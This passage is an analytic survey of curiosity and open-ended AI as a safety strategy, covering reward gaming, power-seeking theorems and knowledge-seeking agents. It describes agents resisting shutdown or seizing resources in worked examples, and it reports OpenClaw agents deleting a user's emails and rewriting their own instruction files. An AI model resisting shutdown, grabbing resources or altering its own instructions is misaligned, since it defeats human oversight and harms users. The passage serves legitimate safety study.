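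To see why this scores well, suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key, which it keeps hidden at first. With a good cipher the output looks like static, and the AI needs about a million bits to record it. The device then reveals the key. The AI can now describe the whole stream as a million 1s encrypted with this cipher and key. That description might take 5,000 bits, most of them for the cipher. The AI's reward is about 995,000, roughly a thousand times what it got from the lamp. The reward is slightly higher in the second round, because the AI already has the cipher and needs only a few hundred bits for the new key.

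The AI never gets bored with this in Schmidhuber's sense. It knows exactly what the device will do, but it can't compress a new stream until it sees the new key, so every round brings the same enormous gain in compression. It learns only a series of random numbers. Science seems less rewarding by comparison, since laws of nature are hard to find and nobody can make more of them.

A defender could change the formula. Schmidhuber writes that other measures of progress are possible, and a designer might, for instance, reward the AI less for a kind of regularity it has seen before. That could deal with this device, but the new formula may still have an equivalent one, and a superintelligence would search much harder for it than its designers had.

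It would be odd to rely on a curious superintelligence being bad at getting what it wants, even though existing agents don't pursue their rewards so thoroughly. A robot that learns by trial and error may never think of building a cipher machine, and people enjoy detective novels, which hide a name and then reveal it, without devoting their lives to the purest form of that pleasure.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied extremely well by something people would find very boring. He also doubts that training by example avoids the problem. An AI might explore Mayan ruins, send probes to Neptune's moons and pass every test of curiosity because its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by emptying the solar system of atoms.

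### Interest in people and concern for them

Even if somebody managed to build an AI with something like human curiosity, it might still harm people. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the principles and study the rest in simulation. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out.

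Some of this has a good answer. Human civilisation keeps producing new things, which a rat colony does not, and an AI that caged or killed people would stop the process that made them worth watching. A naturalist who wants to know how gorillas live learns little from gorillas in a zoo. Crude simulations are a poor substitute, because a simulated citizen with only a few traffic preferences can't produce anything as unexpected as a symphony. And if Stanley is right that nobody can tell which discoveries will matter later, a curious AI has a reason not to destroy anything it can't replace.

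These considerations count against exterminating people immediately, but they fall well short of supporting Musk's conclusion. A reserve with a few thousand inhabitants would preserve most of the options, and a civilisation at war is at least as eventful as one at peace. People also use matter and energy that the AI could put to other purposes. A superintelligence would compare Earth with the most interesting thing it could build in its place, rather than with Mars, as Musk did. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

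People might also stop being surprising, and a curious AI could lose interest in them even earlier. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a self-improving system has to guess what it will learn from something before it spends effort on it. They prove, under certain assumptions about how data arise, that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same pattern in three simple kinds of computer program. Human societies are very different from simple programs, so this may not carry over. But an AI that relied on this pattern would stop studying people after a long enough time without a breakthrough, even if there was still something to find.

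### Whether paperclips are boring

A popular form of the hope, which needs no theory of curiosity, is that no superintelligence would fill the universe with paperclips because paperclips are boring. A guest known as Lumpenspace said this in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 episode of Shapira's show. Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can plan for any goal and is given the goal of making paperclips. He then asked where the program's boredom would come from if he had not programmed any into it.

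Lumpenspace answered that such a program could not exist. He argued that goals become more varied and easier to revise as intelligence increases, from thermostats to mice to people, and that nothing has ever combined godlike powers with the goals of an insect. Shapira mentioned a celebrated sushi chef who is evidently intelligent but wants only to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that nobody can imagine John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, wanting to be the world's best sudoku player.

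The pattern among animals is real, but they all evolved, and an animal that tired of an exhausted patch of berries ate better than one that didn't. An AI with a different history wouldn't necessarily share the trait. Yudkowsky has long argued that boredom is a particular human value that doesn't come with intelligence. An agent with a fixed goal does need to try different methods to find out which works best, but once it is confident of the answer, further variety makes it less effective at achieving the goal.

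Schmidhuber's agent would get bored with paperclips, since its designers gave it a reward that runs out when it stops learning, but it would not be bored by the same things we are. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that what teaches a human something need not teach an AI anything, because the two learn differently and know different things. They allow that perhaps general intelligences will eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting. If they don't, a machine might find the formation of fingerprints, Alexander's example, the most absorbing thing about people and find human cooking trivial.

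Lumpenspace put the chance of a universe without biological humans at perhaps 30 per cent, so he was not promising that people would survive. He expected such a universe to contain more of value than the present one, and he was content with that prospect.

### What the AI would have to find interesting

Curiosity would protect people only if the AI wanted knowledge for its own sake. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts the usual interest in truth, which is useful for making predictions, with the interest of a child who loves dinosaurs. An AI with only the predictive kind would keep people only as long as knowing about them helped with something else. The AI would also have to find people more interesting than anything it could make from the same resources, and still do so after centuries of study. Above all, it would have to be interested in people living freely and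 well, because it could satisfy a more general interest in human beings by studying a sample of them, a copy or a war.

That last condition is very hard to get from curiosity. An AI that lost interest in people whenever they were miserable or in cages would in effect care about human welfare, and its designers would have had to give it some idea of what living well means. Musk proposed curiosity partly to avoid making that kind of choice.

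Curiosity could still be one part of a design. In Schmidhuber's formulas, an agent's total reward can be the sum of its curiosity reward and an external reward for solving problems that people set. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. He would rather Musk built an AI that follows orders and then ordered it to be curious, because Musk could still tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people.

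## The case that open-ended systems bring risks of their own

Stanley called open-endedness a different kind of danger but gave few details. Other researchers who study open-ended systems have tried to supply them. They think a system without a fixed goal is harder to control, because the usual way to control an AI is to decide what it should achieve and reward it for that.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a conflict between creativity and control. Hughes and colleagues end their paper on superhuman AI with a discussion of safety. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) gives the longest list of risks. Most of the dangers they describe don't require a machine with goals. A search with no goal could still come up with a lethal virus, so these researchers could be right even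 if Stanley is right that a superintelligence would have no final goal.

### Control at a distance

Someone who wants a program to recognise tumours rewards it for recognising tumours. Ecoffet and colleagues call this directed search. In an open-ended search, the designer has to guess which conditions will lead to something worthwhile, and they distinguish three things that can then come apart:

- the *ideal objective*, which is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed
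- the *explicit incentives*, which are what the algorithm actually rewards
- the *agent incentives*, which are what the agents produced by the search try to get for themselves.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that someone had run biological evolution to produce a beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which doesn't include intelligence. The agents it produced want food and sex, but they also use birth control, which works against the incentive to reproduce. In directed search, the ideal objective and the explicit incentive are usually almost the same, so the designer has one less gap to worry about. They compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

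They don't think every gap is bad. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life, such as justice, love and intellectual work, exists because people stopped serving evolution's incentive. A designer might therefore want the agents to stop serving the incentives of the search that made them. But that would be risky, since the agents could end up with values much worse than ours.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between control and progress with two societies trying to develop the same technology. The first lets its scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, which might include a recipe for a biological weapon. In the second, a central agency assigns the work and restricts who may read the results, and the society makes little progress. The researchers say they don't know how to get most of the first society's benefit at the second's level of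 risk, and that they have few confident recommendations.

The biological evidence is mixed too. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape what evolution has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest.

Hughes and colleagues add that if a reward-driven robot misbehaves, its designer can change the reward, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change. A system exploring all of mathematics or all possible proteins might also end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. They therefore think open-ended systems need guidance to be useful as well as safe, and call the solutions to such problems "minimum specifications" for any system worth building.

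Sheth and colleagues point out that a constraint on an open-ended system may stop working as the system acquires new skills and changes its surroundings. For example, a ban on sending emails might keep a program from contacting strangers only until it learns to publish web pages.

### Understanding, tracing and keeping up

People can't guide a system sensibly unless they understand at least some of what it produces. Hughes and colleagues expect understanding to get harder as the artifacts become more complex. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a search that invents new kinds of neural network with their own ways of learning. Neuroscientists have spent a long time trying to reverse-engineer the human brain, and a search could produce new designs much faster than people can study them at that pace.

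Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. But the definition doesn't ensure that people can always follow the system, which can keep running after that point. An AI with a better memory than ours might go on learning from it.

Sheth and colleagues also think open-ended systems are hard to trace. A small change early in a run can lead to completely different results later, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a harmful outcome or find its cause. Many oversight methods compare a normal run with one that has a single change, and investigators learn little from that comparison if the two runs soon have nothing in common.

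This is a real difficulty for systems that deal with people or the physical world. It is less serious for a search run entirely inside a computer, because its operators can record the random numbers and every intermediate result and replay the search exactly. A replay shows what happened, but not which early event mattered. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of the problem by stopping a search partway, making several copies, continuing each with different random numbers, and seeing how far they diverge.

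Open-ended systems could also affect society. Sheth and colleagues worry that new things will arrive faster than people can understand or regulate them, as happened to some extent in the Industrial Revolution. They also worry that people will lose their say in the direction of science and that people's values will gradually adapt to what the machines produce. Hughes and colleagues mention flash crashes, in which automated trades set off more automated trades and prices collapse within minutes. They note that governments would have to choose between acting before they know enough and waiting until a harmful invention is entrenched.

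These fears about very fast innovation are reasonable, but they have little to do with whether the innovation has a goal. A company's AI that invented things just as fast, only to increase profits, would put the same strain on parliaments and courts.

Hughes and colleagues' last category is risk from the whole arrangement of people and machines, even if each part is safe. Two systems that are open-ended on their own might both stop producing anything new when they interact. Hughes and colleagues count this as a danger because a society that has stopped learning can't respond to new problems. Sheth and colleagues also list wasted resources, though waste is hardly a danger. For example, FunSearch, a DeepMind program that evolves other programs, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins.

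### When a safety check expires

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system the way an inspector certifies a car, by examining it in January and reasonably expecting it to be much the same in June. They express the problem in a formula.

Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ would do, and let $M_t$ stand for everything the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk of a future artifact is the harm that the observer expects from it:

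$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The observer accepts an artifact if this is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

In words, there is one future artifact that looks safe enough today, and a later one that doesn't.

Suppose an AI designs a new chemical every week, the risk of each chemical is the probability that it poisons someone, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 per cent. Next week's chemical is a solvent very like the earlier ones, and an inspector puts its risk at 0.2 per cent. She has much less idea what chemical the system will design a year from now, and puts its risk at 4 per cent. She would be wrong to approve the whole system on the basis of next week's solvent.

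The advice is sound, but the formula doesn't capture why the situation is worrying. Both estimates rely on today's knowledge, so the inspector can already see that the later chemical is too risky. The formula doesn't cover the much worse case in which she puts both risks at 0.2 per cent and the later chemical turns out to be a nerve poison. It does cover a factory that plans to make soap this year and explosives next year, even though that factory is not open-ended.

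A better formula would compare her estimate today with the one she would make later, knowing more. But if her estimates are well calibrated, today's estimate is the average of those she might make later. Some things would still turn out worse than she expected, but she would not be too optimistic on average. To show that open-ended systems systematically defeat safety checks, Sheth and colleagues would need to show that inspectors tend to underestimate the harm in unfamiliar things. Perhaps they do, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't imply this, since a nervous inspector might overestimate the harm.

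By definition, an open-ended system is also learnable, so the inspector's predictions improve as she watches. She should therefore keep checking, as Sheth and colleagues recommend. But her predictions may still not be good enough by the time the dangerous artifact arrives.

### From novelty to harm

A program could keep proving surprising theorems, each of which helps mathematicians understand the later ones. It would be open-ended by the definition, and nobody could predict what it would prove next year. It would also be harmless, apart from rare exceptions such as a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in use. If every theorem has zero harm, the estimated risk is always zero and certification never fails, however novel the theorems are.

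Sheth and colleagues partly concede this. A second version of their condition measures how badly an artifact fits human values instead of how much harm it does. They say this version is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also needs a notion of human values. The version about harm likewise needs something beyond novelty and learnability, though they don't say so there.

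The argument lacks a premise about the system's field, which is that some of the things the system could produce there are harmful and that people would be unable to identify them in time. This premise is false for most mathematics but plausible for biology. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, mentions new toxins, modified pathogens and entirely new biological agents among the things AI could help someone design. Sheth and colleagues use a similar example, in which a system makes a series of scientific discoveries and one of them enables a dangerous biological agent.

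Hughes and colleagues say the danger is greater when an open-ended system acts on its surroundings immediately. If the system only prints a protein design, people have a chance to examine it, but a robotic laboratory might make the protein before anyone checks the design. Exploration can be dangerous even when the final result is good, because the search may have to try something terrible on the way. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find what its designers want without ever testing a catastrophic candidate.

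A fixed objective makes a system easier to predict, but less so than Sheth and colleagues suggest. They say that a reward helps people predict what a system will do, since the system will favour whatever earns more. People could predict that AlphaGo would win, but not how. The designers of the boat-racing program knew that it would try to score points, but did not foresee that it would go round in circles. Many of the accidents that worry safety researchers happen even when people know the system's objective.

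### Agents with chores to do

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, so they look for early signs in existing agents. Several of their examples involve OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can work in a person's accounts and files.

Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which a user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the record of the conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting her emails, and she couldn't stop it remotely. As Sheth and colleagues say, the agent "continued pursuing its task objective", so the failure didn't require an agent that explored by interest.

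In a more relevant case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. A safety check on the first day would not have covered the agent as it was by then. However, an agent that rewrote its instructions to do the same chores more efficiently would have created the same problem.

Sheth and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents' behaviour drifts over time and responds to incentives. These examples are good evidence that people need better ways to supervise long-running agents that can change their own instructions, but weak evidence about open-endedness, because none of them includes a comparison between an open-ended agent and an ordinary one.

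### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle" in any open-ended system, so that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public collection of add-ons grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

That is one case, and it doesn't show that the vulnerabilities came from novelty. Any software that thousands of strangers extend in a hurry is likely to have security holes, even if none of the add-ons is novel. Sheth and colleagues don't derive their claim, and it is wrong as a universal rule. The theorem-proving program could produce more theorems, and more surprising ones, on a faster computer without hurting anybody.

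A weaker version is believable if people can check only so much. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week, and a system produces 20 designs that take two hours each to examine. She can check them all, but if the system produces 40, she can check only half. If those 40 are also unfamiliar enough to take four hours each, she can check only a quarter. In a field where an unchecked design may be dangerous, both speed and novelty then reduce safety. But if the reviewer hired colleagues or got better tools, speed, novelty and safety could all improve together. Sheth and colleagues themselves assume that something like this is possible when they propose ways to improve oversight.

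Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, propose a different impossible triangle and do give a derivation. They argue that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from people, and remain as safe as it was at the start. They treat people's standards of safety as a probability distribution over possible outputs, $\pi^*$, and write $\Theta_t$ for the state of all the agents after $t$ rounds of training on their own output. Since nothing from outside gets in, the agents can't gain information about those standards:

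$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality allows mutual information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline. Wang and colleagues base their argument for a decline on sampling. A rare but important safe behaviour may not appear in one round's training data, and then nothing in that round helps the agents retain it.

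In this argument, isolation causes the trouble, and novelty plays no part. One failure that Wang and colleagues describe, agents falling into repetitive loops, is the opposite of open-endedness. Their result is a good reason to keep outside correction in any system that trains on its own output, whether or not that output is novel.

### Objections that Sheth and colleagues consider

Some researchers hope that groups of open-ended agents will develop cooperation by themselves and need little control from above. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not survive in a long-running system with fewer constraints. They add that agents who coordinate well can also make a failure bigger, which seems right because groups can cooperate to do harm.

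Others see open-ended search mainly as a safety tool, because its varied results can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test would miss. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes an evolutionary search that found diverse images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Other researchers tested the control system of a car's door locks with novelty search, which favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues call this an important argument but say that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Both points are true, and which matters more would depend on the application, including whether the search can stay in a simulation, as it can for door locks, or involves an agent acting in the real world with a bank account.

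A third group doubts that anyone can enforce safety on open-ended systems without ruining them, and fears that too much caution would delay valuable science. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early study of the risks, not broad limits on development. This is milder than their opening position that the risks must be addressed "before further development". It also doesn't resolve the doubt about enforcing safety, because studying a risk early doesn't show that anyone can control it.

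### What any system that keeps learning would share

The strongest objection to the claim that open-ended systems bring risks of their own is that the risks are real but not special to open-endedness. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from a 2019 paper in which Lehman shows how five standard problems in AI safety arise in evolutionary computation, including in ordinary searches with a fixed measure of success. For example, a small mutation to a safe robot controller may produce one that makes the robot fall over, and a robot that evolved in one environment may behave badly when it meets something new. Lehman left open whether a divergent search, one that branches out instead of improving a single score, would raise different problems. A year later, he and his co-authors argued that it would.

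Other accounts of AI risk already include many of the same dangers. A table in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists "risks from continually learning agents" and has a separate category for unsafe exploration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts unexpected harmful behaviour among the risks of general-purpose AI as a whole. Even the summary by one co-author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, is titled *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, which describes a broader class of systems than open-ended ones.

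Sheth and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and say that several of the risks they describe appear in a weaker form in systems that merely have memory or adapt. Outdated guidance and expired safety checks are among these, since they can arise in any system that changes after people have examined it. Causes can also be hard to trace in any system with a long and complicated history.

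Open-endedness plausibly adds two sources of risk. One is the indirect control that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, which leaves a designer with no target to correct when the results are bad. The other is a constant pressure toward new behavior. An agent that learns to manage a warehouse may keep adjusting for years, but it will probably settle into habits that its supervisors have seen before. A search that rewards novelty moves away from whatever it has already done, including everything that people have checked.

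Both would make a system harder to supervise, but it is unclear by how much. A fair test would take two systems with the same abilities, memory and tools, reward one for novelty and the other for reaching a fixed target, and count the harmful results each system's supervisors missed. None of the papers by Ecoffet and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues, or Sheth and colleagues reports such a comparison.

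## Whether an explorer would still seek survival and resources

Stanley does not expect instrumental convergence in a superintelligence. His critics can reply that an agent that wants to keep exploring still has reason to seek survival and resources, even if it doesn't know what it will be exploring in ten years. It can't discover anything after it is switched off, and while it runs it needs electricity, computers and probably laboratories, as well as enough freedom to follow up what it finds.

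Stanley's own account of discovery strengthens the reply. If nobody can foresee which stepping stones will matter, an explorer can't know whether it will need a telescope or a gene sequencer. An agent that wants to build one bridge can stop collecting things when it has enough steel, concrete and workers, but an agent with unpredictable interests does better with things that suit almost any purpose, such as energy, money and computing power. Omohundro's chess robot wanted money and computing power for chess, while the explorer would want them for needs it can't yet predict.

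All of this assumes that the agent cares about its future discoveries, but an agent can explore without caring about them. A small calculation shows how much this difference matters.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent finds 10 new things a year and has 10 years left to run. It can accept immediate shutdown, keep exploring at its current rate, or spend two years only acquiring resources and then explore at twice the rate.

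| Choice | Future finds | With $k=10$, $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown now | $0$ | 0 |
| Carry on | $kn$ | 100 |
| Double its resources first | $2k(n-2)$ | 160 |

If the agent wants to make as many future discoveries as possible, shutdown is its worst choice and gathering resources is its best. Gathering is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than four years left. If extra resources were less useful, so that doubling them raised the rate only from 10 discoveries a year to 12, eight years of exploring would yield 96, and the agent would do better to keep exploring instead of gathering. The reason to avoid shutdown is more robust, because any discovery is better than none.

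Now suppose the agent considers only how interesting its next step will be. Starting a two-year project to acquire power stations would teach it little this week, so it prefers whatever experiment is at hand. It could still explore for centuries as long as someone else supplied its power. It also has no reason to prevent a shutdown planned for next month, because nothing that happens next month affects its choice.

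Most agents would fall somewhere between these two. Let $\gamma$ be the weight an agent gives to a discovery next year compared with one this year, and suppose it can run indefinitely. Carrying on is then worth $k/(1-\gamma)$, and gathering resources for two years first is worth $2k\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. Gathering is better only if $\gamma^2 > 1/2$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. An agent can care much less about the future than this and still want to survive. If it gave next year's discoveries half the weight of this year's, it would not gather resources, but it would still rather keep running than shut down at the end of the year.

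Stanley's description of a mind that follows its interests with no destination in view sounds closest to the agent that considers only its next step. That agent would never build a particle accelerator, which takes years to build and reveals nothing until it runs. Designers could insist on such a short horizon, but the agent would then miss many discoveries. People who want hard discoveries will probably want an agent that looks further ahead, and that agent would have a reason to survive.

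An agent's reason to avoid shutdown also depends on whose discoveries it values. The table counts only the agent's own. An agent that wanted new things to exist, whoever found them, would lose less by shutting down, because people and other machines would keep looking. If they found 1,000 things a year, losing the agent's ten would matter little. Such a preference is a more promising source of restraint than curiosity in general, although a superintelligence might expect to make most of the discoveries itself.

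### Many interests and the cost of conflict

When Shapira asked about a trip to Pluto, Stanley replied that having many interests would restrain the agent. The same invented numbers can be used to test this. Suppose the agent has ten interests, each yielding one find a year, and can double its resources quickly only by taking them from people. The conflict lasts two years, during which the agent finds nothing, and permanently ruins two of the interests because they were about human societies. The other eight then yield 16 finds a year for eight years. That total of 128 is more than the 100 the agent would get over the same ten years by leaving people alone. Peace would be the better choice only if the conflict ruined at least four of the ten interests. Conflict yields more in this example because the extra resources serve all of the surviving interests, which a trip to Pluto would not.

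The possibility of losing is a better deterrent. If the agent sees a 25 per cent chance that people will defeat it before it finds anything more, its expected total falls from 128 finds to 96, and it leaves them alone. Trade could also keep it peaceful. If it could double its resources in three years by buying them, it would make 20 finds a year for the remaining seven, or 140 in total, which is more than the 128 it would make by fighting a war it was certain to win. But these reasons apply only if people are strong enough to threaten the agent or have enough to sell it, and neither might be true if the agent is a superintelligence.

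These reasons for restraint mostly disappear when people are about to switch the agent off, because accepting shutdown would leave it with 0 finds instead of 100. Even if resistance had a 90 per cent chance of failing and would ruin two interests, it would still yield an expected eight finds over ten years. Having many interests can therefore give an agent a reason not to start a war over resources without giving it much reason to accept shutdown. For that, it would need some other reason, such as caring about other people's discoveries or about the people themselves.

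### Theorems about keeping options open

The calculation above concerns one made-up agent. A more general treatment comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

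$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, which is what shutdown is in this model, the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end's power is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it can choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

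Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. In environments with certain symmetries, at least as many arrangements favour keeping options open as favour the alternative. An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour steering away from a nearby ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

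The result for short-sighted agents matches the invented example. When $\gamma$ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, moving toward more options and moving toward fewer are equally likely to be best in the paper's main example. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents gather resources at other agents' expense when they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

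Their theorems do not directly cover an explorer. They assume that a state is worth the same on every visit, so an agent that maximises average reward finds the best state or cycle of states it can reach and stays there forever, while an explorer would keep looking for new ones. An agent that values novelty gets the most reward from a state on its first visit. One could treat every possible history as a separate state, but an endless exploration would then need infinitely many states and never return to any of them, and the theorems assume a finite number. Even if most reward functions favour survival, those that reward curiosity may not.

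There is some direct evidence that curiosity gives an agent an incentive to survive. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with Atari games in which avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game, since a player who dies usually returns to an opening screen it has already seen. The agents in these experiments had no thoughts about their own shutdown, but they had the incentive the critics describe.

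### Agents that nobody has optimised

Real agents are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped that assumption. They consider any procedure that chooses among outcomes and has adjustable settings $\theta$, such as a table of how much each outcome is worth. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement $\phi$ of the settings always reverses a preference for $A$:

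$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. Two of the six possible orders make death the best outcome, and the other four make a fruit the best. A player that seeks the highest value therefore stays alive in twice as many orders as it dies in. With 100 kinds of fruit, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

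This argument assumes very little about the agent. Turner and Tadepalli show that it applies even to a procedure that ignores the values and chooses one of the three outcomes at random, since two of them require staying alive. So an agent with no preference among outcomes could still usually avoid death. This counts against the view that a system is safe simply because it has no particular goal. But the agent does have to choose a final outcome and then bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Stanley's explorer does neither, since it chooses each step for a reason but has no destination.

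Turner and Tadepalli also connect retargetability with skill at exploring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early DeepMind program called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Nobody could have retargeted it to fetch a sword from a later room, because it never encountered the sword. Go-Explore, developed by a group that included Ecoffet, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, explores much more of the game and records how to return to what it finds. Turner and Tadepalli think this makes it more retargetable, and speculate that algorithms in general will become more retargetable as they become more capable. If they are right, a good explorer is dangerous partly because someone else can give it a goal.

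Turner and Tadepalli's theorem could apply to an open-ended agent if the agent has something like an adjustable target, so that changing a setting could make it prefer whales to number theory. If it did, most settings would favour whichever choice left more outcomes within reach. The theorem would not apply if the agent's standard of interestingness were so rigid that no setting changed its choices. Turner and Tadepalli list this exception, but it offers little reassurance. Their example of a procedure that can't be retargeted always chooses death, but a procedure that always seized power would be equally impossible to retarget.

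In both papers, "power" means having many outcomes within reach, which is different from taking anything from people. The papers' examples are leaving a room and avoiding a ghost. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in this sense would disempower others.

### Agents that want only to know

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent that needs no teacher or external reward and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, then asked how such an agent would behave if it could tamper with its own senses, and if the world could tamper with the agent.

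The agent begins with a probability for every environment that a computer program could describe. As it acts and observes, it rules some of them out. If $\rho(h)$ is the total initial probability of the environments still consistent with its history $h$, its utility is

$$u(h)=-\rho(h).$$

For example, if eight environments are equally likely, the agent's utility starts at $-1$. An observation that rules out four of them raises it to $-1/2$, and another that rules out two more raises it to $-1/4$. The agent chooses its actions to know as much as possible at some fixed distance in the future, without counting every small gain along the way.

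Ring and Orseau give the knowledge-seeker and three other agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it sees with anything it chooses. An agent that wants reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. An agent with an ordinary goal makes its goal appear achieved, and one that wants to predict correctly shows itself something predictable. The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can't fake new knowledge because it already knows whatever it would put in.

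He also admitted that this first version, like Schmidhuber's earliest design, could get stuck watching static. The agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) does not count noise as information. It would probably also stop studying Yudkowsky's cipher machine once it understood the machine, because it would learn almost nothing from another random key about what kind of world it was in.

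Survival matters once Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can rewrite it. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive, because it can give itself maximum reward as long as its code is intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a damaged agent would choose its experiments badly. But survival alone doesn't satisfy it, since it could sit safely in a bunker for years and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous" without changing what it wants.

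This is the closest formal support for the critics, and it comes from people who recommended the design. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI because it doesn't deceive itself. The later agent also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This is sensible for an explorer, but permanent shutdown looks like such a trap for a knowledge-seeking agent.

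This support has limits. The agents are ideal reasoners that consider every computable environment, which no real computer could do. Ring and Orseau argue only informally for many of their claims, and they do not discuss gathering resources. Their agent also has a fixed final goal, knowledge, so it is a good model of the curious machines Schmidhuber and Musk have in mind but a poor model of a mind whose interests cannot be measured on a common scale.

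### An explorer that tries everything

Curiosity can also make an agent less likely to survive. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore thoroughly to find the most reward. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. Their theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

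The first step is to show that such an agent keeps trying everything. Suppose it has opened a certain door 50 times, found nothing, and given up. Its experience fits a world where the 51st opening leads to heaven just as well as it fits an ordinary one. The agent has to do well in any world a computer program could describe, including that one, and it can't if it never opens the door again. The same reasoning applies after 51 openings, and to every other plan it keeps getting the chance to carry out.

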